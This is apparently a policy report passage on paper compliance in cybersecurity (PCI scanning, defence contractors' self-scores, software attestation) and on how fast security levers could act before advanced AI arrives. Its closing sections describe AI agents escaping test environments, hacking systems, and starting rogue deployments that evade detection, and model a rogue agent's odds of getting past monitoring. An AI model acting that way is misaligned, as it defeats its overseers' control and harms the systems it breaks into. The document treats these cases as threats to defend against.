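Most of the levers described so far rely at some point on a certificate or a signed statement. Paper compliance is conformity that exists in documents but not in the running systems. It wastes money and misleads anyone who relies on the documents, such as a customer who hands over data because a supplier has a certificate. Researchers built an online shop full of known flaws, and every scanning company they tried eventually certified it with at least seven of those flaws still in place.

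### How conformity parts from security

| Cause | Sign an overseer could notice |
|---|---|
| Narrow scope | An outside scan finds machines that aren't on the certified list |
| Checks on one day a year | Patches, scans and account clean-ups bunch in the weeks before the audit |
| Signed statements nobody tests | Scores fall sharply whenever an outsider checks them |
| Standards that lag attacks | Intruders get into compliant firms by routes that no required control covers |
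| Assessors paid by the assessed | Some assessors almost never fail a client, and other firms switch to them |
| Effort spent on evidence | Compliance spending rises while the same faults return every year |

Most of these signs can have innocent explanations, so each is only a reason to look closer. *Compliance Cautions* (Stevens, Dykstra and colleagues, 2020) mentions organisations that rearranged their networks and teams to reduce what auditors could examine. This can improve security, since a small, isolated system is easier to protect, but it is a problem if an intruder can reach the certified system from one the certificate doesn't cover.

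A burst of patching before an audit is harder to excuse, and it fits the way firms fall out of compliance between PCI DSS assessments. An overseer can spot it by asking for dated records of changes over the whole year. High compliance spending is a more ambiguous sign. One organisation that worked with Stevens and colleagues had 10% of its workforce working only on compliance, but some of those people may have been fixing real faults.

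As early as 2007, Vaas reported in *Security Experts* that some merchants wanted a PCI certificate as cheaply and easily as possible, and that critics thought the system helped them get one. An assessor with a high pass rate may be lenient or may just have well-prepared clients, so the overseer would need to re-examine a few of those clients to find out which.

### The shop with 35 flaws

*Security Certification in Payment Card Industry* (Rahaman, Wang and Yao, 2020) tested the companies that scan online shops for compliance with PCI DSS. These scans and the self-assessment questionnaire are the main checks on most small merchants.

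The researchers built a working online shop with 35 flaws, 29 of which a scanner could in principle detect from outside. They then bought or tried six scanning services as ordinary customers. After each scan they fixed only what the scanning company insisted on, then asked for another scan, until the shop passed.

| Scanner | Price | Flaws found, of 29 | Flaws left when the shop passed |
|---|---|---|---|
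| Approved | $2,190 a year | 21 | 7 |
| Approved | $250 a year | 16 | 15 |
| Two approved, sharing one system | $2,995 and $495 a year | 17 | 18 |
| Not approved | $59 a quarter | 16 | 20 |
| Not approved | $67 a month | 7 | 25 |

Price was a poor guide, since the most expensive service left 18 flaws. All six scanners missed that the shop sent login details without encryption and that an attacker could access its database by typing commands into a login form. All six detected that the database was open to the internet, which the scanning guidelines treat as an automatic failure, but four were lenient and didn't make the researchers fix it.

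The researchers also checked 1,203 real shops for 17 flaws they could detect without disturbing a live site, and 86% had at least one that should have kept them from being certified. The researchers assumed that the shops had passed a scan, because banks require one, but couldn't confirm it. Much of the total also comes from one flaw, a failure to check that scripts loaded from other sites hadn't changed, which 63% of the shops had. If we ignore that flaw, the published counts imply that between 43% and 66% of the shops would still have failed.

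These scans date from 2019, and the scanners may have improved since. The method is still useful because the PCI Security Standards Council could repeat it at any time. The Council already makes companies pass a supervised test before approving them as scanners. Ordering scans anonymously would show whether ordinary customers get scans as good as those in the test.

### What full compliance leaves out

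Stevens and colleagues examined what can still go wrong when an organisation follows a security standard to the letter. They chose three US standards, covering federal tax information, card payments and the electric grid. At least three researchers read each standard line by line, and they kept an issue only if all of them agreed on it.

They found 148 issues. Some rules allowed outdated technology or exposed sensitive data. Others couldn't be enforced as written, left out a necessary step, or were so vague that two readers could follow them differently. Suppose a standard tells firms to review their logs "periodically". A firm that reads them every January complies, but it might not learn of a February break-in for eleven months.

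Four experts, including a co-author of the grid standard and a member of the PCI council, then judged 49 of the issues. They confirmed 36 from their own experience, called ten plausible and rejected three. The researchers had put the most serious issues first, so we can't infer from these 49 how many of the other 99 are real. The study also looked only for what the standards miss, so it doesn't show how much good they do.

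All four experts had seen auditors use such standards as checklists, which defenders of the standards often say nobody should do. The researchers also found no clear process for reporting a fault in a standard, though their work did lead to one change in PCI DSS. A standards body could set up such a process cheaply, much as software makers take reports of flaws in their products.

### Defence contractors' scores for themselves

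US defence contractors have to score their own compliance with NIST 800-171. According to ITG, a consultancy, each contractor starts with 110 points and loses some for every requirement it hasn't fully met, including five for each critical one.

Infosecurity Magazine's *US Defense Contractors Admit Their Rising CMMC Scores May Not Be Accurate* (2026) describes a survey of 302 contractors for CyberSheath, which sells compliance services. The average score rose from +33 in 2025 to +51 in 2026, but the share of contractors that were very or extremely confident in their score fell from 89% to 65%. A score of +51 is 59 points below the maximum, and each missed requirement deducts at most five points, so the average contractor still admits to missing about a dozen requirements or more.

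The fall in confidence could mean that contractors had been inflating their scores, or that they had started to check them properly. The survey took place in May 2026, before outside assessments were due to start in November, and a firm expecting an assessor has good reason to doubt its old answers. To find out, the Pentagon would have to compare firms' scores with the results of independent assessments of the same systems done soon afterwards.

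Government audits have found security gaps, but none measured how common false scores are. For an audit published in 2019, the Pentagon's inspector general chose 26 contractors, though not at random. PubKGroup's *Findings of DoD Audit and Recommendations for Cyber Enforcement* reports that the auditors reviewed the systems of nine and found failures to scan for flaws and to deal with serious ones. Inside Defense reports that contractors also didn't use multifactor authentication consistently and that the military services had no process for checking whether they did.

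A 2022 audit of research contractors found a similar weakness in oversight. Potomac Officers Club's *Defense Contractors Not Doing Enough to Protect CUI, Auditor Says* explains that contracting officers had not verified compliance, and that a newer rule required them to do so only for contracts awarded or modified after 30 November 2020. The DoD Office of Inspector General warned that problems under older contracts could stay hidden.

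In 2023 the Defense Department's inspector general published a list of common weaknesses in contractors' security, after helping with five Justice Department investigations (Mondaq, *Department of Defense Issues Report Critical of Contractor Cybersecurity Compliance*). Investigators chose firms they suspected, so the list is useful for deciding what to check but doesn't show how typical those firms were.

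CMMC's outside assessors were supposed to solve this problem, but they need oversight too. Reuters' *DoD audit flags weaknesses in cybersecurity certification vetting, heightening compliance risks* (2026) summarises a 2025 audit that found the Pentagon hadn't effectively carried out its own procedures for ensuring assessment firms were eligible. The DoD Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the DoD’s Process for Authorizing Third‑Party Organizations* made ten recommendations. The auditors were concerned that the Pentagon couldn't be sure the assessors were qualified, but they didn't find that the assessors were unqualified.

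Government checks can also cover only documents. The Pentagon's assessment centre planned to review contractors' scores by asking for their security plans, according to Inside Defense's *Pentagon agency to conduct contractor compliance survey based on NIST standard*. Reviewing a plan can reveal a careless score, but a firm that writes good plans and ignores them would pass.

### The supplier attestation form

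The US government's form for software suppliers shows how hard it is to ensure that a signed attestation reflects real security practices. Following Executive Order 14028, OMB told agencies in September 2022 to use software only from producers that attested to secure development practices, but the common form didn't appear until March 2024, almost three years after the executive order.

GSA's *Secure Software Development Attestation* (2024) is one agency's version. A company's chief executive, or an employee with authority to bind the company, had to sign that it:

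- protected the systems on which it built software, including with MFA
- made a good-faith effort to keep its own code and outside components secure
- kept records of where its code came from
- checked for flaws before each release and accepted reports of them afterwards

The company could instead attach an assessment by an approved outside assessor, and then nobody had to sign. If it couldn't attest to a practice, it could explain what it did instead and submit a plan for closing the gap. The agency then had to ask OMB for an extension or waiver. A deliberate lie could be a crime. The official estimate for completing the paperwork was 3 hours and 20 minutes, not counting the work of adopting the practices.

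A week after the form's release, CISA opened an online collection point, announced in *Repository for Software Attestation and Artifacts Now Live* (2024). But the Department of Transportation told its suppliers to send their forms to the department and not to CISA's site, and GSA accepted forms by email. Forms are harder to check centrally when they are scattered across agencies.

President Biden tried to add the missing checks in his last week in office. His order, in the Federal Register (2025), acknowledged that some suppliers promised to follow good practice but left well-known flaws unfixed. CISA was to check a sample of suppliers' attestations against technical evidence. The National Cyber Director would publish the results, naming the suppliers, and could refer attestations that failed to the Attorney General.

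These checks never started. In June 2025 President Trump removed the plan for them, although agencies still had to collect the forms, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Trump Cyber Order Changes Biden EO 14144* (2025). Many in the industry took this as a sign that the form would be dropped too, according to Crowell & Moring's *Software De-Simplified* (2026). OMB dropped the requirement on 23 January 2026, 22 months after the form came out.

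In *Adopting a Risk-based Approach to Software and Hardware Security*, OMB director Vought (2026) called the process "unproven and burdensome" and said it put compliance ahead of real investment in security. He added that it had kept agencies from tailoring requirements to their own needs and had ignored insecure hardware. Agencies may still use the form, and they may include a contract term that lets them request a list of a product's software components.

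Other critics thought the form was too weak. It required records of where code came from, but only "to the greatest extent feasible". One quoted by ReversingLabs, a security vendor, expected suppliers to read such phrases in their own favour and to use them against any agency that complained.

In *Changing the Landscape for Software Security Attestation*, Lipner defended the attestation form on behalf of SAFECode, a software industry group. Lipner conceded that the form covered only some of the practices in the government's framework, but argued that a company with a mature security programme could sign it easily, that one signature served every agency, and that agencies didn't have to spend scarce expertise inventing requirements. Morrison Foerster, in *OMB Relaxes Federal Contractor Software Attestation Requirements* (2026), similarly expected the new approach to create more uncertainty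 for sellers.

I think Vought was right that the form was unproven, since nobody appears to have published evidence that suppliers who signed it shipped safer software. But the sample checks would have been the best chance to get that evidence, and the administration had cancelled them seven months earlier. The charge that the form was burdensome is weaker, because it took little time for companies that already followed the practices, and was a burden for the rest mainly because they had not adopted them.

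### Five ways to check, in order of cost

Outside scanning is the cheapest way to check security, because one program can examine thousands of organisations without their help. It works for public web servers and email settings. But six of the 35 flaws in the researchers' test shop could not be detected from outside, including the storage of card security codes in a database.

Machine-readable evidence of the kind FedRAMP 20x collects can fill part of that gap. The setup costs money, but each further check costs very little, so checks can run often and find a fault long before the next yearly audit. The main weakness is that the organisation chooses which systems to connect, so a server it has forgotten won't appear in the results, even if it is insecure. An overseer should compare the list of reporting systems with purchase records and an outside scan to find any that are missing.

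Random audits cost more because people have to examine the systems. However, if an overseer picks organisations at random, it can audit a small share of them and estimate the result for all. Short notice also helps because it gives organisations less time to tidy up before the audit.

In an attack simulation, skilled testers try to break in by any route a criminal might use. This shows whether the controls work together and whether anyone responds to the alarms. A simulation can take weeks and disrupt live systems, so it suits banks and power companies better than small suppliers. Even if the testers fail, a more patient attacker might succeed.

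Penalties for false statements cost the most per case to enforce, because investigators have to prove what the signer knew. Forensic Legibility's *Federal Contract Eligibility Granted on a Security Score* counts the MORSECORP settlement among seven cybersecurity settlements that the Justice Department announced in 2025 under the False Claims Act. Even if all seven had involved the roughly 76,600 organisations that would need CMMC Level 2, each organisation's chance of a settlement that year would have been about 1 in 11,000. McGuireWoods' *DoW Suspends CMMC Phase II Requirements, Launches 60-Day Review* (2026) points out that organisations still risk these penalties while CMMC's outside assessments are on hold.

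Penalties work much better when combined with audits. Suppose a false statement saves a firm $100,000 and the overseer catches 2% of liars. The penalty would have to exceed $5 million to make lying unprofitable on average. If the overseer caught 20%, just over $500,000 would be enough. The wording of the statement also matters, because it is hard to prove that a supplier failed to do something "to the greatest extent feasible".

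### From 95% reported to 67% real

The numbers in this example are invented. A regulator asks 1,000 organisations whether they have MFA on every administrator account, and 950 (95%) say yes. It picks 100 of the 950 at random and inspects their login settings. Of those 100 organisations, 30 have at least one administrator account without MFA.

If the other 850 are like the 100, only 70% of the organisations that said yes were right. Real coverage is then 0.95 × 0.70, or about 67%, assuming the 50 that said no were correct. Because the sample was only 100, the true figure probably lies between 57% and 74%, which is still far below the reported 95%.

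Repeating the audit matters more than getting one precise figure. Suppose that a year earlier, before a new rule, 80% had said yes and an audit had found 10% of those answers wrong. Real coverage would then have been 72%. A regulator that looked only at the questionnaires would see that reported coverage had risen by 15 points and call the rule a success, even though the best estimate of real coverage had fallen by about five points. With samples of 100, the fall could be chance, but a real rise of 15 points would be very unlikely.

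The 67% figure is also an all-or-nothing measure, so the inspectors should record how many accounts lacked MFA and what an intruder could do with those accounts.

### Is weak compliance better than none?

One reasonable objection is that even a badly checked requirement makes some organisations do something. The test shop results support this, since even the most lenient scanner did not pass the shop until the researchers fixed three flaws, including a database anyone could enter without a password.

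The survey of 1,203 real shops is also consistent with shops fixing what the scanners make them fix and neglecting the rest. Three flaws were gone from every version of the test shop that passed a scan, and they turned up in 0%, 0% and 4% of the real shops. Unencrypted logins, which every scanner missed, turned up in 14%. This evidence is only suggestive, because some flaws are rare for other reasons, such as safer default settings in newer software.

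Weak compliance could still be worse than none if customers trust the certificate and stop making their own checks, or if a firm spends money on paperwork that it would otherwise have spent on patching. Both effects are plausible, but the studies above didn't measure either.

A trial could show whether a particular requirement for unaudited attestation is worth keeping. A government could choose half of its new suppliers at random to sign the attestation, ask nothing of the other half, and give both groups the same unannounced tests a year later. The tests should include controls that the attestation doesn't mention. If the signers did better on the listed controls and no worse on the others, the requirement would be worth keeping. If they did worse on the others, the requirement would probably be drawing effort away from those controls. The government could add a third group whose attestations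 it audits, to measure how much auditing helps.

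## Which levers could act in time for highly capable AI

If a dangerous new AI capability were six months away, only a platform requirement could plausibly get a new control into use in time at most of the organisations it applies to. With two years, insurers and existing certification programmes could probably do it too, and an order to government agencies might. New laws and new certification requirements have usually taken longer. These estimates apply to controls such as MFA and EDR, which take months to install. An order to patch one flaw can work in days if the power to issue it already exists.

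### The levers side by side

This table gives times in months. "Decide" runs from the public proposal or announcement to the final rule. "Notice" is the wait until the rule takes effect. "Comply" is any further time until most of those covered have the control working. Every entry is an estimate, usually based on one or two cases.

| Lever | Decide | Notice | Comply | Who is reached | Likely ceiling | Ease of checking |
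|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Platform requirement | 1–10 | 1–2 | 2–8 | The platform's own users | About 95% of users told to comply | Very easy, at each login |
| New rule at an existing certification gate | 1–12 | 6 | 0–3 | About 550 cloud services | Near 100%, because the rest lose their certificates | Fairly easy, from regular reports |
| Insurance condition | 1–6 | 6 | 4–8 | Firms that buy cyber cover | About 90% of insured firms | Hard, mostly signed answers |
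| Order to agencies | 1–5 | 6 | 6–18 | About 100 US agencies | 75–95% | Easy for public servers, hard for internal settings |
| Legal duty | 12–27 | 24–36 | 0–48 | Everyone in scope | Unknown | Varies, often self-declared |
| Contract standard | 24 | 24–36 | 0–12 | Businesses that take cards | About 95% of controls, but every control at only 11–55% of large firms | Moderate, once a year |
| New certification gate | 54 | 25 | 25 | About 76,600 contractors | Unknown (2.6% certified by August 2026) | Good, but too few assessors |

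The platform figures range from a few months, for Google's automatic enrolment of 150 million accounts, to about 20 months, for GitHub's two-factor requirement. They exclude the time these companies spent deciding in private. The first certification row is based on FedRAMP's new patching rules, whose grace period runs until March 2027, so the row's upper bound is a forecast. The other certification row uses the Pentagon's pre-suspension timetable for CMMC.

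The six months for insurance is the time half of an insurer's customers take to reach renewal, if renewals are spread evenly. The compliance time is CISA's estimate for installing MFA, and the ceiling comes from self-reports by Marsh's clients. The time insurers need to change their forms is a guess. The agency row combines the notice given in CISA's recent directives with the pace of the EDR rollout, which reached half of agencies about 17 months after the executive order and three-quarters after 28 months.

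The shorter times for legal duties come from New York's MFA rule. The longer ones come from the EU Cyber Resilience Act and include four years for owners to replace half their old devices. The contract row uses the latest version of PCI DSS, though the drafting time in that row is another guess.

Adding up each row shows which levers would finish within each of three time budgets. "Yes" means even the slow estimate fits, and "perhaps" means only the fast one does.

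| Lever | Total months | Six months | Two years | Five years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Platform requirement | 4–20 | Perhaps | Yes | Yes |
| New rule at an existing gate | 7–21 | No | Yes | Yes |
| Insurance condition | 11–20 | No | Yes, if cover is scarce | Yes |
| Order to agencies | 13–29 | No | Perhaps | Yes |
| Legal duty | 36–111 | No | No | Perhaps |
| Contract standard | 48–72 | No | No | Perhaps |
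| New certification gate | About 104 | No | No | No |

The fast levers have limited reach, because platforms can't control systems they don't run and insurers can't set requirements for firms that don't buy cover. Insurers also lose much of their influence when cover is cheap. Some laws are quick. US breach notification laws took about ten months on average, but they didn't require firms to install anything.

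Officials can save time by preparing rules and orders in advance. FedRAMP was able to respond to CISA's order within six days because it had already drafted and tested its rules. If CISA had an order on phishing-resistant MFA ready to issue, the estimate in the agency row would fall to between 12 and 24 months, so even the slow case would fit within two years. Drafting takes few resources, so it is probably worth doing even if the capability arrives later than people fear.

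### How much time AI progress leaves

Whether a lever can act in time depends on how fast AI is progressing, and progress seems to have sped up. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, spent 11 weeks examining research at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. It looked at internal performance data, computing power and staffing, and interviewed about 15 employees. METR's main estimate, summarised in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026), is that Anthropic is improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to help from AI.

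The estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace, depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when it includes other companies' models. Suppose a forecaster had expected some capability in 24 months at the old pace:

| Speed compared with before | Months until the capability |
|---|---|
| 1.1 times | 22 |
| 1.4 times | 17 |
| 2 times | 12 |
| 2.9 times | 8 |

At METR's central estimate, an order to agencies that takes 13 to 29 months would miss the date instead of possibly meeting it. At 2.9 times, only a platform requirement or a new rule at an existing gate would have a chance of finishing in time. The table also assumes that the pace stays constant from now on, but METR found no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year, so the dates could be earlier still.

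This evidence comes from one company and mostly concerns tasks with clear answers, so it may not carry over to breaking into a well-defended network. Outsiders also can't check much of it. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, and that much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations. In its companion *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from the company's July models were low, but thought those models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research.

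Policymakers can't wait to find out how fast AI will progress, because waiting uses up the time they have to act. It seems safer to start the levers that would take full effect within a year and treat the slower ones as protection in case AI progresses more slowly.

### What a deadline cannot speed up

A deadline works best on people who could act but have been putting it off, and does much less when they are waiting for something they need, such as a budget for log storage, new code for an old application, a trained assessor or a planned factory shutdown.

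Patching is the best-measured example. Verizon's 2026 study of data breaches covered more than 13,000 organisations. Help Net Security's *Verizon DBIR* (2026) reports that they fully fixed only 26% of flaws in the Known Exploited Vulnerabilities (KEV) catalog in 2025, down from 38% a year earlier. The median time to fully patch a flaw rose from 32 days to 43. The data predate the surge in AI-assisted bug-finding, so AI doesn't explain the decline.

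A heavier workload explains at least part of the fall in the share of flaws fully fixed, from 38% to 26%. The median organisation had 16 catalogued flaws to patch, up from 11, according to CISO Platform. Multiplying these numbers by the shares fixed gives about four fully fixed flaws in each year (0.38 × 11 and 0.26 × 16). This is only a rough check because it mixes a median with an overall share, but it suggests that organisations' capacity to fix flaws stayed about the same while the number to fix grew.

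Qualys, a security company that supplied data for Verizon's study, counted individual copies of these flaws on individual machines. Abbasi (2026), in *Inside the 2026 Verizon DBIR*, gives these figures:

| Copies of KEV flaws | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Total | 295.8 million | 527.3 million |
| Still open 28 days after listing | 27% | 35% |
| Patched before CISA listed the flaw | 16.6% | 12.1% |

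The percentages imply that organisations closed about 216 million copies within 28 days in 2024 and 343 million in 2025. That is an increase of nearly 60%, but they still fell further behind because the total grew by 78%. Qualys also found that the median time from detection to closure held steady at nine days. This is consistent with Verizon's 43 days, which seems to measure how long an organisation takes to patch a flaw everywhere, since the last few machines often take the longest.

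Verizon suggests these figures might be a first measurement of a "speed of light" for patching, a limit on any process that depends on people to sort flaws, approve changes and wait for maintenance windows. Abbasi concludes that no amount of extra staff or tools will close the gap without automation. But Qualys sells such automation, and four years of data can't establish a permanent limit. Organisations patched about a quarter of the world's PHP services in under a week in October 2026, so they can patch faster when a single flaw causes widespread alarm. They probably couldn't do that for 16 flaws a year, let alone hundreds.

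A shorter deadline could still help if it came with permission to postpone other work, which is the idea behind BOD 26-04. Someone also has to check that agencies are sorting flaws properly. Denis Calderone of the security firm Suzu Labs doubted that anyone would check, given deep cuts to CISA's budget and workforce (quoted in Mascellino 2026, *CISA Orders Agencies to Patch by Risk, Not Severity*).

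### How soon attackers arrive

Attackers use only a small share of flaws, so it is worth sorting flaws to decide which to fix first. The security company VulnCheck counted 100,000 publicly disclosed flaws in 2026 by mid-November, of which 1,363, or about 1.4%, were known to have been exploited, according to The Straits Times' *Surge in software patches likely behind recent tech outages, experts say* (2026). But attackers can be quick with the flaws they do choose. They successfully attacked PHP on researchers' decoy servers about five days after CISA told everyone to update. Even in well-run security programmes, 60% to 70% of instances of flaws in CISA's Known Exploited Vulnerabilities (KEV) catalogue are still open after seven days, according to CISO Platform.

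AI probably further shortens the gap between a patch's release and attacks on systems that haven't installed it. A patch shows an attacker which code has changed, but working out how to exploit the old code used to take skill and time. *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes* (Grantham-Philips, Chan and Huamani, 2026) cites a Google report that hackers now use language models and AI agents for this work.

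### When hurried patches break things

Patching faster can also cause outages, a risk that became a public issue in November 2026. Within about a week, outages hit Microsoft's email and office software, JPMorgan Chase, Apple, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the US air traffic system, where flights stopped for more than four hours. Cybersecurity experts and US officials told Reuters that hurried patching was probably a major factor.

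The evidence linking individual outages to emergency patching is weaker than that suggests. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, attributed the NSA's outage to patching after the PHP alert, which he said had left some systems unable to "come back up". The NSA said its network went down during scheduled routine maintenance, which could include such patches. Microsoft blamed a hidden defect in a network fix it had been rolling out since the summer, which is unlikely to have been an emergency patch. JPMorgan cited a software bug, and Apple cited an internal update. Grantham-Philips and colleagues report that the government and companies found no evidence linking the outages to each other or to a cyberattack.

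Rushed patches could still plausibly cause outages. Yuval Itzchakov of A Security, a company that sells automated attack testing, told Reuters that emergency patches now go into core systems within hours, often without full testing, and change components that everything else depends on. An organisation can reduce the risk by patching a few servers first, watching them for several hours and then patching the rest. A three-day deadline leaves time for this, but a deadline of a few hours might not. Regulators should therefore count outages caused by patches as well as late patches.

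### Whether AI tools shorten the work

AI has made software flaws faster to find, and software makers are producing far more fixes. Anthropic previewed its model Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, and SiliconANGLE (2026) reports that it had found thousands of flaws by early June. By Qualys's count, Microsoft addressed more than 1,200 flaws in November 2026, nearly 20 times as many as in November 2025.

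As reports of software flaws multiply, an organisation trying to comply with a patching rule has more patches to install. The Center for Internet Security's *Security Stagflation* compares the situation to an economy with rising prices and stagnant output, because the capacity to fix flaws isn't growing with the number of reports. The volume of reports has already led the software project cURL and a reward programme run by HackerOne to stop accepting bug reports for payment.

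There is much less evidence on whether AI also speeds up testing and installing patches, which is what matters for adoption. Verizon's figures end in 2025. Justin Cappos, a computer scientist at New York University, told the Associated Press that AI was "not quite as good" at creating patches as at exploiting bugs. Anne Neuberger, a former White House cybersecurity official who is now a technology investor, thought AI was more valuable to defenders than to attackers, but said that patching at scale could cause problems.

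Automation has made FedRAMP authorisations much faster under 20x, but it consists mostly of ordinary scripts, and a provider must still have the controls in place.

AI could plausibly help with two of the slowest tasks: rewriting old applications to support MFA and testing patches before installation. A good test would randomly assign AI tools to half of a group of similar agencies and compare how long each half takes to patch every affected machine, how many outages it has and how many staff hours it uses. The number of flaws found would be the wrong measure, because it can rise while protection gets worse.

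### Executive Order 14409

The main US response to AI-enabled attacks came on 2 June 2026, when President Trump signed Executive Order 14409. The text in the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) sets these deadlines, among others:

| Task | Due | Result |
|---|---|---|
| CISA issues directives to speed up agencies' defence | 2 July | BOD 26-04 on 10 June |
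| The Treasury forms a clearinghouse to find flaws and coordinate patches | 2 July | "Gold Eagle", launched by 21 July |
| Agencies design a voluntary framework for AI developers | 1 August | An executive order and an industry accord on AI followed in September |

The date of the clearinghouse's launch is from PYMNTS's *White House Launches ‘Gold Eagle’ AI Cybersecurity Initiative* (2026). CISA took only eight days to issue its directive, so it had presumably started drafting before the president signed the order. Agencies then had until 7 December to meet the patching timelines in full. Even with an existing power and a prompt start, the last deadline fell a little over six months after the president's order.

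The order is much weaker outside the federal government. It directs CISA to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get security tools, including advanced AI models where appropriate. This help addresses a real obstacle, but the order doesn't require these organisations to install anything, and all of it depends on available funding. The budget office also had to look for grant money to develop AI tools that detect flaws, although the shortage seems to be in fixing them.

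The voluntary framework is meant to give defenders a head start. A developer can let the government use a model with advanced hacking abilities for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. SiliconANGLE, citing Politico, reports that an earlier draft would have allowed up to 90 days. Thirty days is too short for any of the levers to spread a new security control, but it may be enough to find and patch the worst flaws in a few widely used products.

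Coordination has since moved partly away from CISA. On 4 October, Trump announced the "Super Intelligence Force", a task force to work with infrastructure operators and AI companies. Geller (2026) notes in *White House AI task force faces expertise, partnership challenges* that CISA had no visible role in it, even though CISA already works with many of those operators.

### The dispute over hardening

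Some people who worry about advanced AI think faster adoption of ordinary defences would change very little. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that a superintelligent AI would defeat humanity in ways nobody can foresee, much as a beginner can be sure of losing to a chess master without knowing which moves will beat them. MFA and EDR block attacks that people already understand. A system that could improve itself rapidly could look for unknown flaws or persuade an employee to let it in. A rule that raised MFA adoption from 60% to 90% would then make almost no difference.

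In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, the AI policy researcher Helen Toner considers a different threat, people who use AI to hack infrastructure or make biological weapons. The first model with a dangerous ability may need a huge computing cluster, but the cost of matching it falls quickly, and a couple of years later a model with the same ability may run on a high-end gaming chip. Trying to keep that ability away from everyone for good would become steadily more invasive and less effective. Toner uses the term "adaptation buffer" for the limited period after the first such model appears and before the ability is widely available, when defenders know what is coming and can prepare.

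Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan similarly argue in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* that restrictions on AI models rely on a single chokepoint, whereas resilience spreads defences across society. They also point out that automated bug-finding tools have outperformed people for years, and that defenders coped because they had the same tools and better access to their own systems. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* treats adaptation as a complement to limits on AI systems.

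Kapoor and Narayanan's precedent is less reassuring for a hospital than for a software company. Large technology firms could build the older tools into their testing, but many hospitals and schools still can't patch on time. Kapoor and Narayanan accept that such organisations will be at real risk. They also observe that an attacker doesn't have to go through the slow process of organisational adoption. Because defenders must go through that process, the length of the buffer matters a great deal.

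If defenders have a couple of years, as Toner suggests, platforms, insurers and existing certification gates could spread a control in time. Kapoor and Narayanan put the gap between the best models and publicly available ones at a few months at most. If they are right, hardly any lever could spread a control between a capability's appearance and its use by attackers, so the work would have to begin when the capability is only forecast. Toner favours better forecasting for this reason, as well as modest delays in releasing dangerous capabilities.

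Faster progress at one company brings the first dangerous model forward, but it doesn't necessarily shorten the buffer between that model and the date others catch up. If AI speeds up everyone's research, both dates come sooner and the buffer probably shrinks.

Toner doesn't extend the argument to an AI takeover and is "much less sanguine" that adaptation would help there, because people have no experience with machines more capable than themselves. Toner also doubts that buffers would be enough if several new threats arrived within a few years. So the two sides disagree less about superintelligence than they first appear to.

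The harder case is an AI system that acts against its developer's wishes but isn't overwhelmingly capable. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) concludes that agents inside AI companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a minimal "rogue deployment" (a group of agents running without people's knowledge). Nextgov reported in September 2026 that OpenAI agents had accessed Census and SEC data and tried to hack an Education Department website. Logging, strict access rules and quick patching could catch or slow such systems.

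Security controls that give useful protection against one AI agent may give very little against a more capable one. Suppose a rogue agent has to get through five steps, such as stealing a password and copying itself to another server, and defenders have a 20% chance of noticing each one. The agent gets through unnoticed about 33% of the time (0.8^5). If a more capable agent cuts the chance of detection to 2% per step, it gets through unnoticed about 90% of the time (0.98^5).

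| Threat | Would faster adoption of ordinary controls help? |
|---|---|
| Criminals using widely available AI | Yes, especially at hospitals, schools and small firms |
| Thieves trying to copy an advanced model | Yes, at AI developers and the companies that host them |
| A rogue AI agent of limited ability | Probably, mainly at developers and hosts |
| A superintelligent system seeking control | Very little once it exists |

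Hardening might still give people more time before the last threat arrives, by stopping a weaker system from spreading or a thief from starting a rival project with a stolen model. How much time is unknown, and it helps only if people use it to make advanced AI safer. AI developers' own security is therefore the most important place to apply the levers if the main worry is takeover, though small hospitals and utilities probably matter more if it is crime.

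### Levers on AI developers

Only a few companies build the most advanced models, which makes checking them much easier than checking 76,600 defence contractors. What most needs protecting is a model's weights, the numbers it learned in training. A thief who copies them can run the model without its developer's safeguards. The main levers stood as follows in early December 2026:

| Lever | What it asks of developers | Status |
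|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and code of practice | Adequate protection of the most capable models | In force, with fines possible since August 2026 |
| US defence act for fiscal 2026 | Security rules for AI contractors | Law since December 2025, but binding only through contracts |
| Insurers' AI exclusions | Nothing directly | Some insurers exclude AI losses, most are silent |
| Bills in the US Congress | Evaluations, with government power to block dangerous models, and in one case approval before release | None has passed |
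| Executive Order 14409 | Voluntary early access for the government | In force, with no licensing |

The EU's duty is the furthest along. The AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", roughly the most capable ones, to protect both the model and the equipment it runs on. The code of practice, published in July 2025, gives them one way to comply. Signatories must define which attackers their security should withstand, including insiders, and choose measures to match, such as multi-factor authentication, which the code lists. Signing is voluntary, but the duty applies to non-signatories too.

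The European Commission gained the power to fine these developers in August 2026, more than five years after it proposed the AI Act in April 2021. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. On 4 December, Reuters relayed a Bloomberg report that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI as soon as that month, after both disclosed that AI agents had escaped test environments and hacked other systems. An investigation doesn't itself improve security, though companies may act before it ends.

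In the United States, section 1513 of the defence act requires the Pentagon to write a security framework for its AI contractors, covering risks such as theft, tampering and insiders. Congress pointed to CMMC as a programme to build on, but the Pentagon has suspended CMMC's outside assessments. The shortage of assessors need not delay this rule, because CMMC's certified assessors could form roughly 367 teams and ten developers would need only ten. However, few assessors are likely to know how to protect model weights. A developer could also avoid the rule by giving up its Pentagon contracts.

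Insurers put little pressure on developers to improve security, and most insurers in RAND's study took no position on AI losses. If a policy excludes those losses, the developer bears them and has some reason to be careful, but the insurer has no reason to inspect its security. A policy that covered theft of model weights only if the developer passed an attack simulation would do more to improve security. Insurers may hesitate to offer one because they have almost no past claims to price it from.

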